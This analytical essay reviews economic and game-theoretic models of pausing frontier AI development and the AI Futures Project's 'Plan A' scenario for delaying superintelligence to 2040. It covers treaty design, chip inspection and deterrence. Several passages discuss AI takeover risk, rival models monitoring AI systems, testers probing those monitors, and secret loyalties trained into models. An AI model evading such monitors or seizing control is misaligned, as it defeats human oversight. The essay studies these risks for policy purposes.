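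[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*),

where *F* is capability, *h* is the state hazard per month, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, speed is how fast capability is growing, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves both hazards.

A company that moves half as fast spends twice as long at each level of capability, which doubles its state hazard but leaves its step hazard unchanged. So if safety research achieved nothing, steady slow progress would be more dangerous than fast progress.

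In the model, three quarters of the hazard at full speed comes in the last three months. The main risk figures are 75% at full speed and 40% with a 12-month pause, the same as in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, another of Gan's papers. Both figures are guesses by the AI Futures Project, which meant the 40% for strict regulation, but Gan applies it to a pause at the start. For a pause to lower the risk to 40%, each month of safety research at its usual level has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan built this reduction into the model, so the results aren't evidence that a year's pause would cut the risk this much. The model can be used to work out what else would follow if the guess were right.

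One result is a test for when a pause helps. Let *A*(*t*) be all the hazard still to come after month *t*, *w*(*t*) the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model, and *m* the rate at which safety research during the pause reduces later hazard. A short pause lowers the total risk if

*m* × *A*(*t*) > *w*(*t*).

At the start, the remaining hazard is 1.386, equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month of research removes about 0.119 of it, while pausing for a month adds only 0.002. These effects become equal at month 15.9. After that, a pause raises the total risk because the company is holding a very dangerous model and little hazard remains for new research to reduce.

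Gan's model bears on the claim that late time is worth more than early time. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results keep their value, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start. With most of the company's research computing power moved to safety, the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless. The best pause then starts at month 9.2 and leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, against 30% for an immediate one. But the model begins after AI has automated software engineering, a point that Larsen and colleagues would, in 2022, have called late, so it gives no reason to pause years earlier.

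### When the ceiling and the deadline conflict

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.049 a month, shared among three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times that, so the company has to halve it almost six times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay.

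This is less comfortable than it looks, because the company also has to build the AI, and nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any plan works. At 0.69 or above, one plan works. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

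When a company can't meet both the deadline and the ceiling on monthly risk, the regulator has to relax one of them, unless someone finds better safety methods or makes the final model less dangerous. Keeping the ceiling and giving up the deadline can raise the total risk, because the company faces a lower risk each month but for many more months. Gan tests a rule that slows the company just enough to stay under the ceiling. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed and full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, the rule makes the company finish up to 52 months late and raises the risk to about 95%. Even over the planned 30 months, a company could obey the ceiling throughout and still run a 77% risk, so anyone who wants to limit the total risk should cap it directly.

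Gan's deadline is also the opposite of a dated goal, because it sets a date by which AI must reach a level of capability, while a dated goal sets a date before which an explosion must not happen. If AI automated software engineering in January 2030, Gan's regulator would need AI to beat top experts by July 2032. Someone aiming to reach 2040 without an explosion would want to prevent that for another seven and a half years. More productive safety research can't reconcile the two, because the deadline comes from the rival, which would have to stop as well.

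The model represents the rival only as a fixed number of months. Gan also assumes that the company obeys the rules, that regulators can measure its hazard, and that the danger ends once AI beats top experts. The last assumption matters a lot for anyone who thinks superintelligence is the main threat.

### Why a pause between rivals gets harder to keep

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a follower six months behind that agree to pause work on more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either could secretly resume the paused work, so the agreement depends on how long the other has to find out and respond.

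The follower makes progress through its own research and by copying the leader. In Gan's model its speed is

own research + 0.106 × gap,

where the gap is the difference in capability and speed is progress per month. At first, copying provides 81% of the follower's progress, but there is less to copy as the gap closes. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

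During the pause the gap stays the same, but the follower keeps accumulating chips. Gan assumes that four times as many chips make research twice as fast, so the follower's research could go twice as fast after each year of the pause. It would catch up in 8.61 months if it started cheating after one year, and in only 5.74 months if it started after two. The leader would still appear equally far ahead but would have less than half the time to respond.

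To find out when this breaks the agreement, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country cheats and the other never responds, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Gan bases these payoffs on an assumed 10% chance of catastrophe if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Without inspections, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

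Inspectors find cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month. If a cheat needs *w* months to catch up, the chance that nobody notices in time is e^(−*mw*). If somebody does notice, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only the payoff of an open race. Cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1) ≤ 2.5 − 1,

which requires at least a 32% chance of discovery in time. As *w* shrinks, inspectors have to find things faster to keep the same chance, and faster inspection costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will pay more than that. At the cost Gan assumes, this buys enough inspection only while catching up takes at least 6.89 months. The last review date at which both countries would still choose to cooperate is therefore month 18.9.

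That date moves to month 25.5 if the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors can check it, because the pause is then safer and worth more to both sides. Halving the cost of inspection moves the date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the first day. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so those two countries could never agree at the original inspection cost.

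An agreement to pause could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 6.7% after a 24-month mutual pause. But the 6.7% figure applies only if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI, for example by intervening to stop it. If both programmes run to completion, the chance is 79% even with the pause, and 99% without it.

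Doubling the length of the takeoff barely changes the date on which cooperation breaks down, but the same pause then removes much less of the risk.

| Result in *Agreements Have a Clock* | Takeoff of 18 months | Takeoff of 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up time at the start of the pause | 12 months | 12 months |
| Catch-up time after 24 months | 5.74 months | 5.80 months |
| Last supportable review date | Month 18.9 | Month 19.1 |
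| The same with matched safety research | Month 25.5 | Month 31.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if both race | 80% | 87% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a 24-month mutual pause | 6.7% | 26.1% |

Month 18.9 depends on payoffs and inspection costs that Gan chose for illustration, so it is not a forecast. The payoffs also assume that racing is much less risky than it is in the simulations. With the simulated risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than start a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it. Safety research eventually makes a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but cooperation then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

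Deterrence in this model is also weak. At the minimum level of inspection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% would take six times as much inspection, more than either country would support even at the start. Overtaking the leader may be worth less than Gan assumes. In the simulation, a follower that cheats for the full 36 months passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first.

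The shrinking catch-up time is more robust than the date, and it's a serious problem for long pauses. The AI Futures Project's plan for 2040 includes a five-year pause. By Gan's equation, a follower that started cheating after five years would need a little over a month to catch up. Inspection would have to cost less than a sixth of what Gan assumes, and if the leader took two months to restart, no amount of inspection would be enough.

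A treaty could prevent most of this decline in catch-up time by limiting chips as well as research. In the model, catch-up time shrinks only because the follower's computing power grows, so it would stop shrinking if the chip supply stopped growing. In reality, better algorithms would still shorten it, though more slowly. A limit on chips is therefore much more necessary for a pause meant to last until 2040 than for a one-year pause.

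### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Two countries must each want an agreement before they can keep one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple game to show when a common objection to a moratorium on superintelligence is wrong. The objection is that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

Two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, so with *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states get −*C*. A winner that paused is always safe, while one that raced has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe. If *s* is the chance that a state's system is safe, its expected payoff is

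chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + chance of losing × [*s*ʳ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ʳ)*C*],

where *s*ʳ is the same chance for its rival.

Racing also improves a state's odds of winning. The size of this boost is *B* = 0.15/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about how to build superintelligence and whether it is possible. With high uncertainty, rushing helps less. Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state then prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

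*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *Q* − 1,

and prefers to pause even against a rival that races if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *Q* − 1.

The table shows how large *C* has to be in some cases. Except in the third row, the winner takes everything.

| Situation | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
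| Equal states, σ = 0.1, *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning, σ = 0.1 | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Its rival, with a 12% chance, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, a state will join a mutual pause if the gap in value between defeat and catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. If the ratio is above 8.9, it will pause whatever its rival does. Between these two thresholds, each state will pause or race depending on which it expects the other to do. Both prefer the mutual pause, so better diplomacy and inspection can then help bring it about.

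A clear lead can prevent a joint pause. If *C* is 2, two equal states could agree to pause. But if one state has an 88% chance of winning, it would pause whatever its rival did, while the rival would race in either case because it sees a pausing leader as its only real chance to win. If *C* is 5, the rival would join the pause.

So the critics are right only about states that fear defeat nearly as much as catastrophe, or more. A government that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill its whole population should put *C* well above 1.6, but one that expects an expensive accident might not. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. This is evidence that concern has spread, but not that any government would accept a higher risk of defeat to avoid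 catastrophe.

The game makes a moratorium look better than it might be in practice, because a state that pauses can still win, and always safely, which a pause until 2040 wouldn't guarantee. The game also uses the same 15% for both the danger of racing and the speed it provides, so raising the danger to Gan's 75% makes reckless development enormously faster. Equal states are then willing to join a mutual pause at any *C*, but the added speed makes them unwilling to pause against a racing rival unless *C* is about 300. Each state chooses only once, so a moratorium that ends in 2040 is the same in the game as a permanent one.

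### When everyone knows the end date

A known end date changes how people behave before it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing. They could buy chips, build data centres and plan training runs without breaking any rule on research. Everyone with an interest in the outcome can also concentrate their lobbying around that date.

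Countries may go further and cheat. Suppose each year of mutual restraint is worth 1 to each country, and cheating brings a single gain of 3 but ends the restraint for good. In January 2030, with ten years to go, a country that cheats loses 10 to gain 3. In January 2038 it would lose only 2, so it does better by cheating. But if both countries expect the agreement to collapse in 2038, they have only two years of restraint left to lose in January 2036, and the same reasoning repeats back to the day they signed. Governments rarely plan through this many steps, but they would easily see the advantage of cheating in 2038.

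None of the three models solves this end-game problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has no dates, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* has only one developer. *Agreements Have a Clock* comes closest because its pause has a scheduled end. After month 31.8 of the 36, a follower that starts cheating no longer has time to overtake before the leader restarts, but it can still gain a lot. By Gan's equation, a follower that cheated for the last three months would close about three quarters of the gap. Gan doesn't put a value on this gain, and says the game no longer applies that close to the end.

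Legal preparation may be the bigger danger. If chips kept doubling every six months, developers would have 64 times as many after a 36-month pause, and by Gan's assumption their research would restart eight times as fast. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, because the company would later spend less time at the most dangerous levels. This result depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed, which is hard to believe of a race in which every developer restarts on the same day and has little time to test one model before building the next.

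Restraint is easier to sustain without an end date. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that care only about their own profits. Safety improves at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety. The firms can keep pace with safety forever if each expects the other to race as soon as it stops doing so. This works whenever keeping pace is at least as good for both firms as racing, at every level of capability they will reach. When the danger is too low, they race, because faster growth in profits outweighs the risk to them. Their restraint depends on the state of safety, so it amounts to a conditional goal.

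If both firms knew they would race from January 2040 anyway, this threat would lose its force as the date approached. How soon depends partly on how quickly each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that learn of a rival's progress only after a delay, and find that at intermediate levels of danger, pacing fails if the delay is too long. A firm that broke away shortly before the end date would face no response if the date arrived before its rival found out. In the example of the two countries, if inspectors found cheating fast enough to cut the gain from 3 to 0.9, the agreement would be worth keeping even in its last year.

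Renewal can also help, because it makes the end uncertain. If the two countries renewed their agreement each year with probability *q*, they could expect 1/(1 − *q*) years of restraint, counting the current one. Cheating for a gain of 3 would then not be worthwhile if *q* were at least two thirds. Gan agrees that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier but leaves it out of the model. Gan instead uses review dates to let the countries demand faster detection as the catch-up time shrinks, or bring the restart forward if they can no longer afford enough inspection.

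Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the countries can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. This is better than a fixed date with nothing planned after it. But a country that wants to race only has to refuse both the conditions and the extension, and anyone who expects that will start preparing to race in year four.

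It would be safer for restraint to continue by default until the countries agree that the conditions for ending it have been met. Countries would be more reluctant to sign such a treaty because it would be harder to leave, so it might need a right to withdraw at short notice. That right would bring back some of the end-game problem, but nobody would know the end date in advance. A treaty built around 2040 could set that year as the earliest that countries may vote to end their restraint.

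## A detailed scenario: delaying superintelligence to 2040

These models reduce a long pause to one or two decision-makers and a few numbers. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, instead describes the years to 2040 in detail, with superintelligence arriving only at the end. It is the fullest published account of a world that reaches a named year without an intelligence explosion.

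A scenario like this can show whether the parts of a plan fit together. The six authors think most AI policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. For example, someone writing about a ban on new chips has to decide what happens if a factory refuses to let inspectors in in 2031, and the ban may then seem less workable than it first did.

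A scenario can't show how likely a plan is to succeed, and its detail can make the plan seem more likely to succeed than it is. If a story depends on ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

Plan A calls itself a recommendation. It assumes governments carry it out, then predicts what would follow. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they have reason to. The scenario is therefore better evidence about whether China would accept such a deal than about whether America would offer it.

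### From a race to a deal

In the scenario, 2027 and 2028 look much like today. AI agents change how people work but still need people to manage them, and AI is the main topic of the 2028 election. According to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing. The real schedule may be tighter, because 80,000 Hours gives the end of 2028 as Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research, which would be before the deal.

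Alexander says the team spent much of its time on whether China would agree. It concluded that China plausibly would, because the Chinese government has similar fears about AI and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie.

Neither government trusts the other, so each needs to know where the other's chips are. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so new chips are easy to track. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

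Each country then moves its chips to licensed data centres that the other can audit. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology needs another year or two of work. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

### Slow progress in the open

Data centres that train new models have to publish what they do, including each model's design, training methods and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers keep users' conversations private. Outside researchers can then look for dangerous practices in training, and a chief executive would find it much harder to train a secret loyalty into a model. Publication also lets other companies catch up, and dozens around the world eventually do.

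The two countries set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. Most of the improvement comes from more computing power. Companies may still research new algorithms but must publish them, and the countries in the deal decide which ones are too dangerous to use, as Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*.

Under the ceiling, AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything arrives in the mid-2030s instead of around 2030. The countries then stop raising the ceiling while researchers work on alignment.

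Kokotajlo described that work to 80,000 Hours in stages. At first nobody trusts the AI systems. Models from rival companies monitor everything they do, and testers keep trying to get past the monitors. Researchers then change the training until the systems are honest in every situation they can test. That honesty might not hold in new situations, but it would be enough for researchers to put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment methods that do hold in new situations.

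He gives several reasons why this takes years. Today's models do much of their reasoning in readable written steps. A design that reasoned in unreadable internal signals might be five times as efficient. A company in a race could hardly reject such a design, but the deal would allow everyone to reject it together.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the length of a slowdown is a good but imperfect proxy for how much it reduces the risk of AI takeover. The amount of safety work matters more, and so does whether researchers can study the kind of AI that will be dangerous. Solving alignment well enough might take hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed, but capable AI could do it much faster. Similar reasoning led Larsen and colleagues in 2022 to value extra time later more than extra time earlier.

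### Why the slowdown would feel fast

The ceiling limits how capable each AI system is but allows companies to run many more copies. Expert-level AIs are like extra skilled workers who are cheaper and faster than people, and their number can double once or twice a year as factories make more chips and robots. They start with desk work and later do physical work too.

GDP is growing at about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033. Governments worry that faster growth would be destabilising, so they limit it to about one doubling a year by capping the number of chips and robots and selling permits for them. According to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post, world GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year on average.

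By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs. The permits pay for a dividend to every citizen. In *Introducing Plan A*, this dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, while an economy doubling every year would grow only fourfold. The dividend figures therefore depend heavily on the price adjustment and are a poor guide to how people would live.

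Kokotajlo thinks people would like the abundance but find the social change "bewildering and scary". He expects new ideologies and political factions to replace many of today's. He says that even if AI stopped improving now, people would spend the next twenty years finding uses for existing models, with effects comparable to the internet's.

The growth estimates are among the least certain parts of the scenario. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the authors overly optimistic, "but not crazy", and thinks the plan would survive much smaller economic effects. Smaller effects might even make the plan easier to keep, because the countries would have less new wealth and power to fight over.

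If Plan A is right about growth, it still has the problem that fast science can produce new weapons. The plan confines the fastest growth to special economic zones that all the countries monitor. This would help with large factories, but making a biological weapon takes far less space.

### Is 2040 a target?

In the last years of the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and in 2040 they give aligned AI the final say over a few critical matters, such as nuclear weapons. Human governments still make policy, but no leader can use the missiles or the army for a coup. An intelligence explosion follows soon after.

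The scenario includes dates to make it concrete. The handover comes in 2040 because the authors guess that people could trust AI enough by then, as the sympathetic review *Plan A by AI 2040* also notes. Alexander writes that the intelligence explosion comes so soon after the handover "just for narrative flow". If the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, he would give them that long.

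The year in Plan A's title therefore comes from a guess about when a condition will be met, followed by a storytelling choice, and is not a target. Plan A's goal is conditional, so the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. Alexander reports that the team would recommend going slower or faster if the evidence changed.

The authors also have reasons not to wait too long. Agreements break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. China might hide the 1.5% of chips that inspectors couldn't find, and the authors calculate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Training also gets cheaper, until a university's computers might be enough to build something dangerous. Waiting also leaves time for other disasters.

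Alexander concludes that the work should be finished within a decade or two. If the deal is made in 2029, that means between 2039 and 2049, so 2040 is at the early end. In his description of the plan, expert-level AI works on alignment for about ten years from the mid-2030s, until around 2045. If alignment still wasn't solved by 2050, everyone would have to keep waiting under the plan's condition, just as waiting became much more dangerous.

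### If the deal breaks down

Plan A stops AI from improving itself quickly, but it greatly increases the number of chips in the world. If the deal collapsed, countries could race much faster than if they had never made it. The AI Futures Project answers this risk with "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to return everyone to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

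The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them without attacking American soil, and China might build its own in Canada. American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If either country caught the other cheating, it could shut down the other's AI.

Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder". By the team's figures, computing power grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan assumes that chips speed up research less, but the explosion would still be 100 times faster by 2040 and take less than four days.

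Inspectors who needed a week to detect cheating would therefore be too late. A cheat could also copy its best models elsewhere before losing its data centres, or disable the shutdown devices in advance.

Davidson worries most that countries wouldn't punish a cheat, because the fear of retaliation that stops them from launching nuclear attacks would stop them here too. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy American data centres, but it would then lose its own. Both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could soon rebuild. By the mid-2030s, those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy.

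China would have another reason to hold back. In the scenario, it has 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35%. But countries may also keep a reserve of chips in storage, in proportion to what they had before the deal, which gives the United States 80% of the stored chips and China 8%. If they destroyed all their other chips, China would go from having about half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. The threat to destroy chips is much more believable from the United States, which would increase its lead and might even be tempted to exaggerate a Chinese violation.

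*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for not saying how the countries would settle a disagreement before destroying each other's most valuable investments. Kokotajlo's description of the deal gives a partial answer. He compares it to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who didn't trust each other stayed in constant contact. If hundreds of people on each side talked every day, they would probably catch many misunderstandings, but they would still need rules for deciding who was right.

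Davidson would start by banning new chips and data centres and letting software improve slowly. If that went badly, countries could still switch to building more chips, whereas scrapping existing chips would be very hard. But algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and more efficient models may be harder to understand.

The number of chips also affects how much a hidden project matters. If a project has 1.5% of the world's chips in 2030 and can't get more, it has 0.015% by 2033 and 0.00015% by 2040. Open projects would be so much larger that they could probably stay ahead of it. If the world stopped making chips, the hidden project would keep its 1.5%. Building more chips therefore protects against a small hidden project but makes it more dangerous if the delay openly collapses. Davidson isn't sure which risk is worse, and thinks the authors aren't sure either. His suggestion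 to start with fewer chips is sensible because more can be built later.

### Who holds power

Plan A spreads power in several ways. No company has a monopoly, the published training records show what values each model has learned, and AI systems from different companies and countries monitor one another. Kokotajlo compares the transparency rules to ingredient labels on food.

The plan is weaker on what happens when people stop working. Kokotajlo says that governments have less reason to care about citizens who contribute little to the economy or the military. A dividend replaces people's wages but not their power to strike or refuse an order, and a government that pays nearly everyone's income could threaten to stop paying. Plan A could therefore bring about part of what the second clause of the dated goal is meant to prevent.

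The handover raises a similar problem, because people may not be able to overrule an AI that has the final say over weapons. The authors would allow the handover only after very strong evidence that the AI is aligned, but it would still be a failure under a strict version of the dated goal.

Alexander is less worried about the chip controls. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he compares them to the rules for factories that make the sedative Xanax, which most people never notice. He expects the controls to make AI chips one of the more annoying American industries to work in, but to have little effect on freedom elsewhere. That seems right as long as dangerous AI needs a large data centre.

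Davidson warns of a different danger. Plan A helps China nearly catch up in chips and gives it every published algorithm, so if the deal then failed, China would have a better chance of winning the race than it has today. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases this one.

### The alternatives and the odds

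The authors compare Plan A with four other responses.

| Plan | What the United States does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Agrees with China to develop AI slowly and openly | The deal has to survive for years as chips pile up |
| **B** | Slows down, and sabotages Chinese AI to stay ahead | It could lead to war |
| **C** | Slows down only as far as its lead over China allows | A few months are probably too short to solve alignment |
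| **D** | Lets its companies race | People probably lose control of AI, or a few people gain control of everyone else |
| **S** | Agrees with others to stop building more capable AI, as in MIRI's proposed treaty | The ban may collapse with alignment still unsolved |

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of" and considers Plan S the main alternative that also avoids a race. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 argues that a permanent halt would probably collapse within years or decades, perhaps in worse political conditions, and that hidden projects would become more dangerous the longer it lasted. But Plan A could also collapse, and the chips added under it would then make the race faster. If a deal seemed likely to last only five years, Plan S might well be safer.

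According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these estimates imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports lower estimates from the authors, at 3% to 15% for Plan A and 25% to 50% for Plan D. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, which may explain the difference.

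A plan can be useful even if it is unlikely to be adopted. But someone choosing how to spend the next two years should also prepare for the case where no deal happens, which is much more likely by the authors' own figures.

### Objections and replies

Many readers find the story too lucky. Mowshowitz replies that some unlikely things always happen, so a scenario without any would be even less likely. This justifies including surprises, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the surprises in a plan have to be mostly good ones. In *Plan A* (2026), a post written the day after the launch, Larsen admits to great uncertainty and asks people to write rival plans as scenarios in similar detail. Comparing Plan A with those would be fairer than comparing it with proposals whose difficulties nobody has yet worked out.

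The scenario depends most on luck in its politics. A reader of the launch post doubts that a presidential candidate would connect AI with China in the way the plan requires. The reader also asks why the government wouldn't just take over the AI companies if voters disliked them as much as the scenario suggests. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that counting chips doesn't determine who ends up stronger. Plan A attracts China by letting it catch up, which is what Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that kept America far ahead would look to Beijing like containment.

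Friedman's objection is stronger than most complaints about the inspections. Inspectors may be able to count chips and read training records, but no device can verify that a future president will keep the deal, or that a government will destroy its rival's data centres when the time comes. The authors reply that both countries would fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other. As in the game by Roussel and colleagues, the outcome depends on how bad each government thinks catastrophe would be compared with defeat.

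Other critics doubt that capability would stay under the ceiling. One commenter discussing Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that millions of AI systems as good as top human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, whatever the rules. Others worry that somebody outside the big data centres will find a far more efficient way to train AI.

Defenders reply that the plan restricts dangerous algorithms as well as chips, and that most advances in algorithms require a lot of computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed for training falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 177,000 between 2029 and 2040. If the deal slowed the rate to 1.5-fold a year, it would fall by a factor of only about 86. The plan could probably survive the slower rate but hardly the faster one, and publishing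 so much research makes the slower rate harder to achieve.

Delay would also mean more deaths if AI could cure diseases sooner. Alexander answers that progress under Plan A would still be much faster than most AI enthusiasts expect, with a cure for cancer by 2035. He says that if AI will lead only to a few clever products in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. A reader at Astral Codex Ten points out that people who see AI as a normal technology would disagree, because they think the best preparations for that world are quite different. In that world the ceiling might rarely stop anyone, but companies would still have to publish their research and build data centres in other countries. Those burdens matter, but they are small compared with losing control of superintelligence.

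Some people object to the scenario's ending even if everything goes to plan. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* calls a handover to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and prefers Plan S. A reply argues that a ban on all AI progress can't last for millennia. This is a good argument against a permanent ban, but it gives little reason for a handover in 2040, when most voters would have had about a year to get used to trusting AI. Since the date is only a guess, the handover could come much later without changing the rest of the plan, as long as the deal held.

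### Starting at home

In the scenario, the deal with China comes before serious regulation in the United States. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also says it may be better to begin this way.

They argue that American rules would slow China too, because Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American algorithms. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy. The United States could also start without waiting for China, and American officials would get practice at inspecting data centres before asking another country to accept the same inspections.

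A country acting alone can't wait for long, however, because in Gan's model a rival six months behind catches up within about a year. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting companies to using 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable would delay the explosion by a year. They say this is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want to use the year to put Plan A or Plan S in place.

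## Proposed treaties and past moratoria: how a pause ends

American rules alone would gain about a year, so a wait until 2040 needs a treaty, and its drafters must decide how it ends. Three published proposals differ on this. *A Narrow Path*, from the nonprofit ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition that lasts at least until two conditions hold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty by MIRI's technical governance team.

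| | *A Narrow Path* | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the ban may end** | Not for at least 20 years | Not before broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly after decades |
| **Who decides** | An international commission oversees the limits | Nobody named | The United States and China, by consensus |
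| **Work in the meantime** | New institutions and a science of intelligence | None specified | Alignment research, and work on misuse, unemployment and concentrated power |
| **If nobody solves the problem** | International oversight continues | The ban continues | The ban continues, unless leaders decide that keeping it has become the greater risk |

### Why 20 years

The ban in *A Narrow Path* would last at least 20 years, and the plan's summary gives no test for ending it. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, ControlAI's director, calls the number a "forcing function". He argues that anyone who has to predict whether a set of policies would stop superintelligence for 20 years must check them all, much as in a mathematical proof, and can't just rely on a feeling that they would help a little.

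Miotti chose 20 years because governments are slow, and he says people who know how long it takes to build institutions tend to find it too short. He agreed with his interviewer's suggestion that the world should really wait as long as it takes to solve the safety problem, and that the number mainly gives people something to unite around. So the goal of the best-known plan with a number in it is to wait until the safety problem is solved, and the number is used for planning and campaigning.

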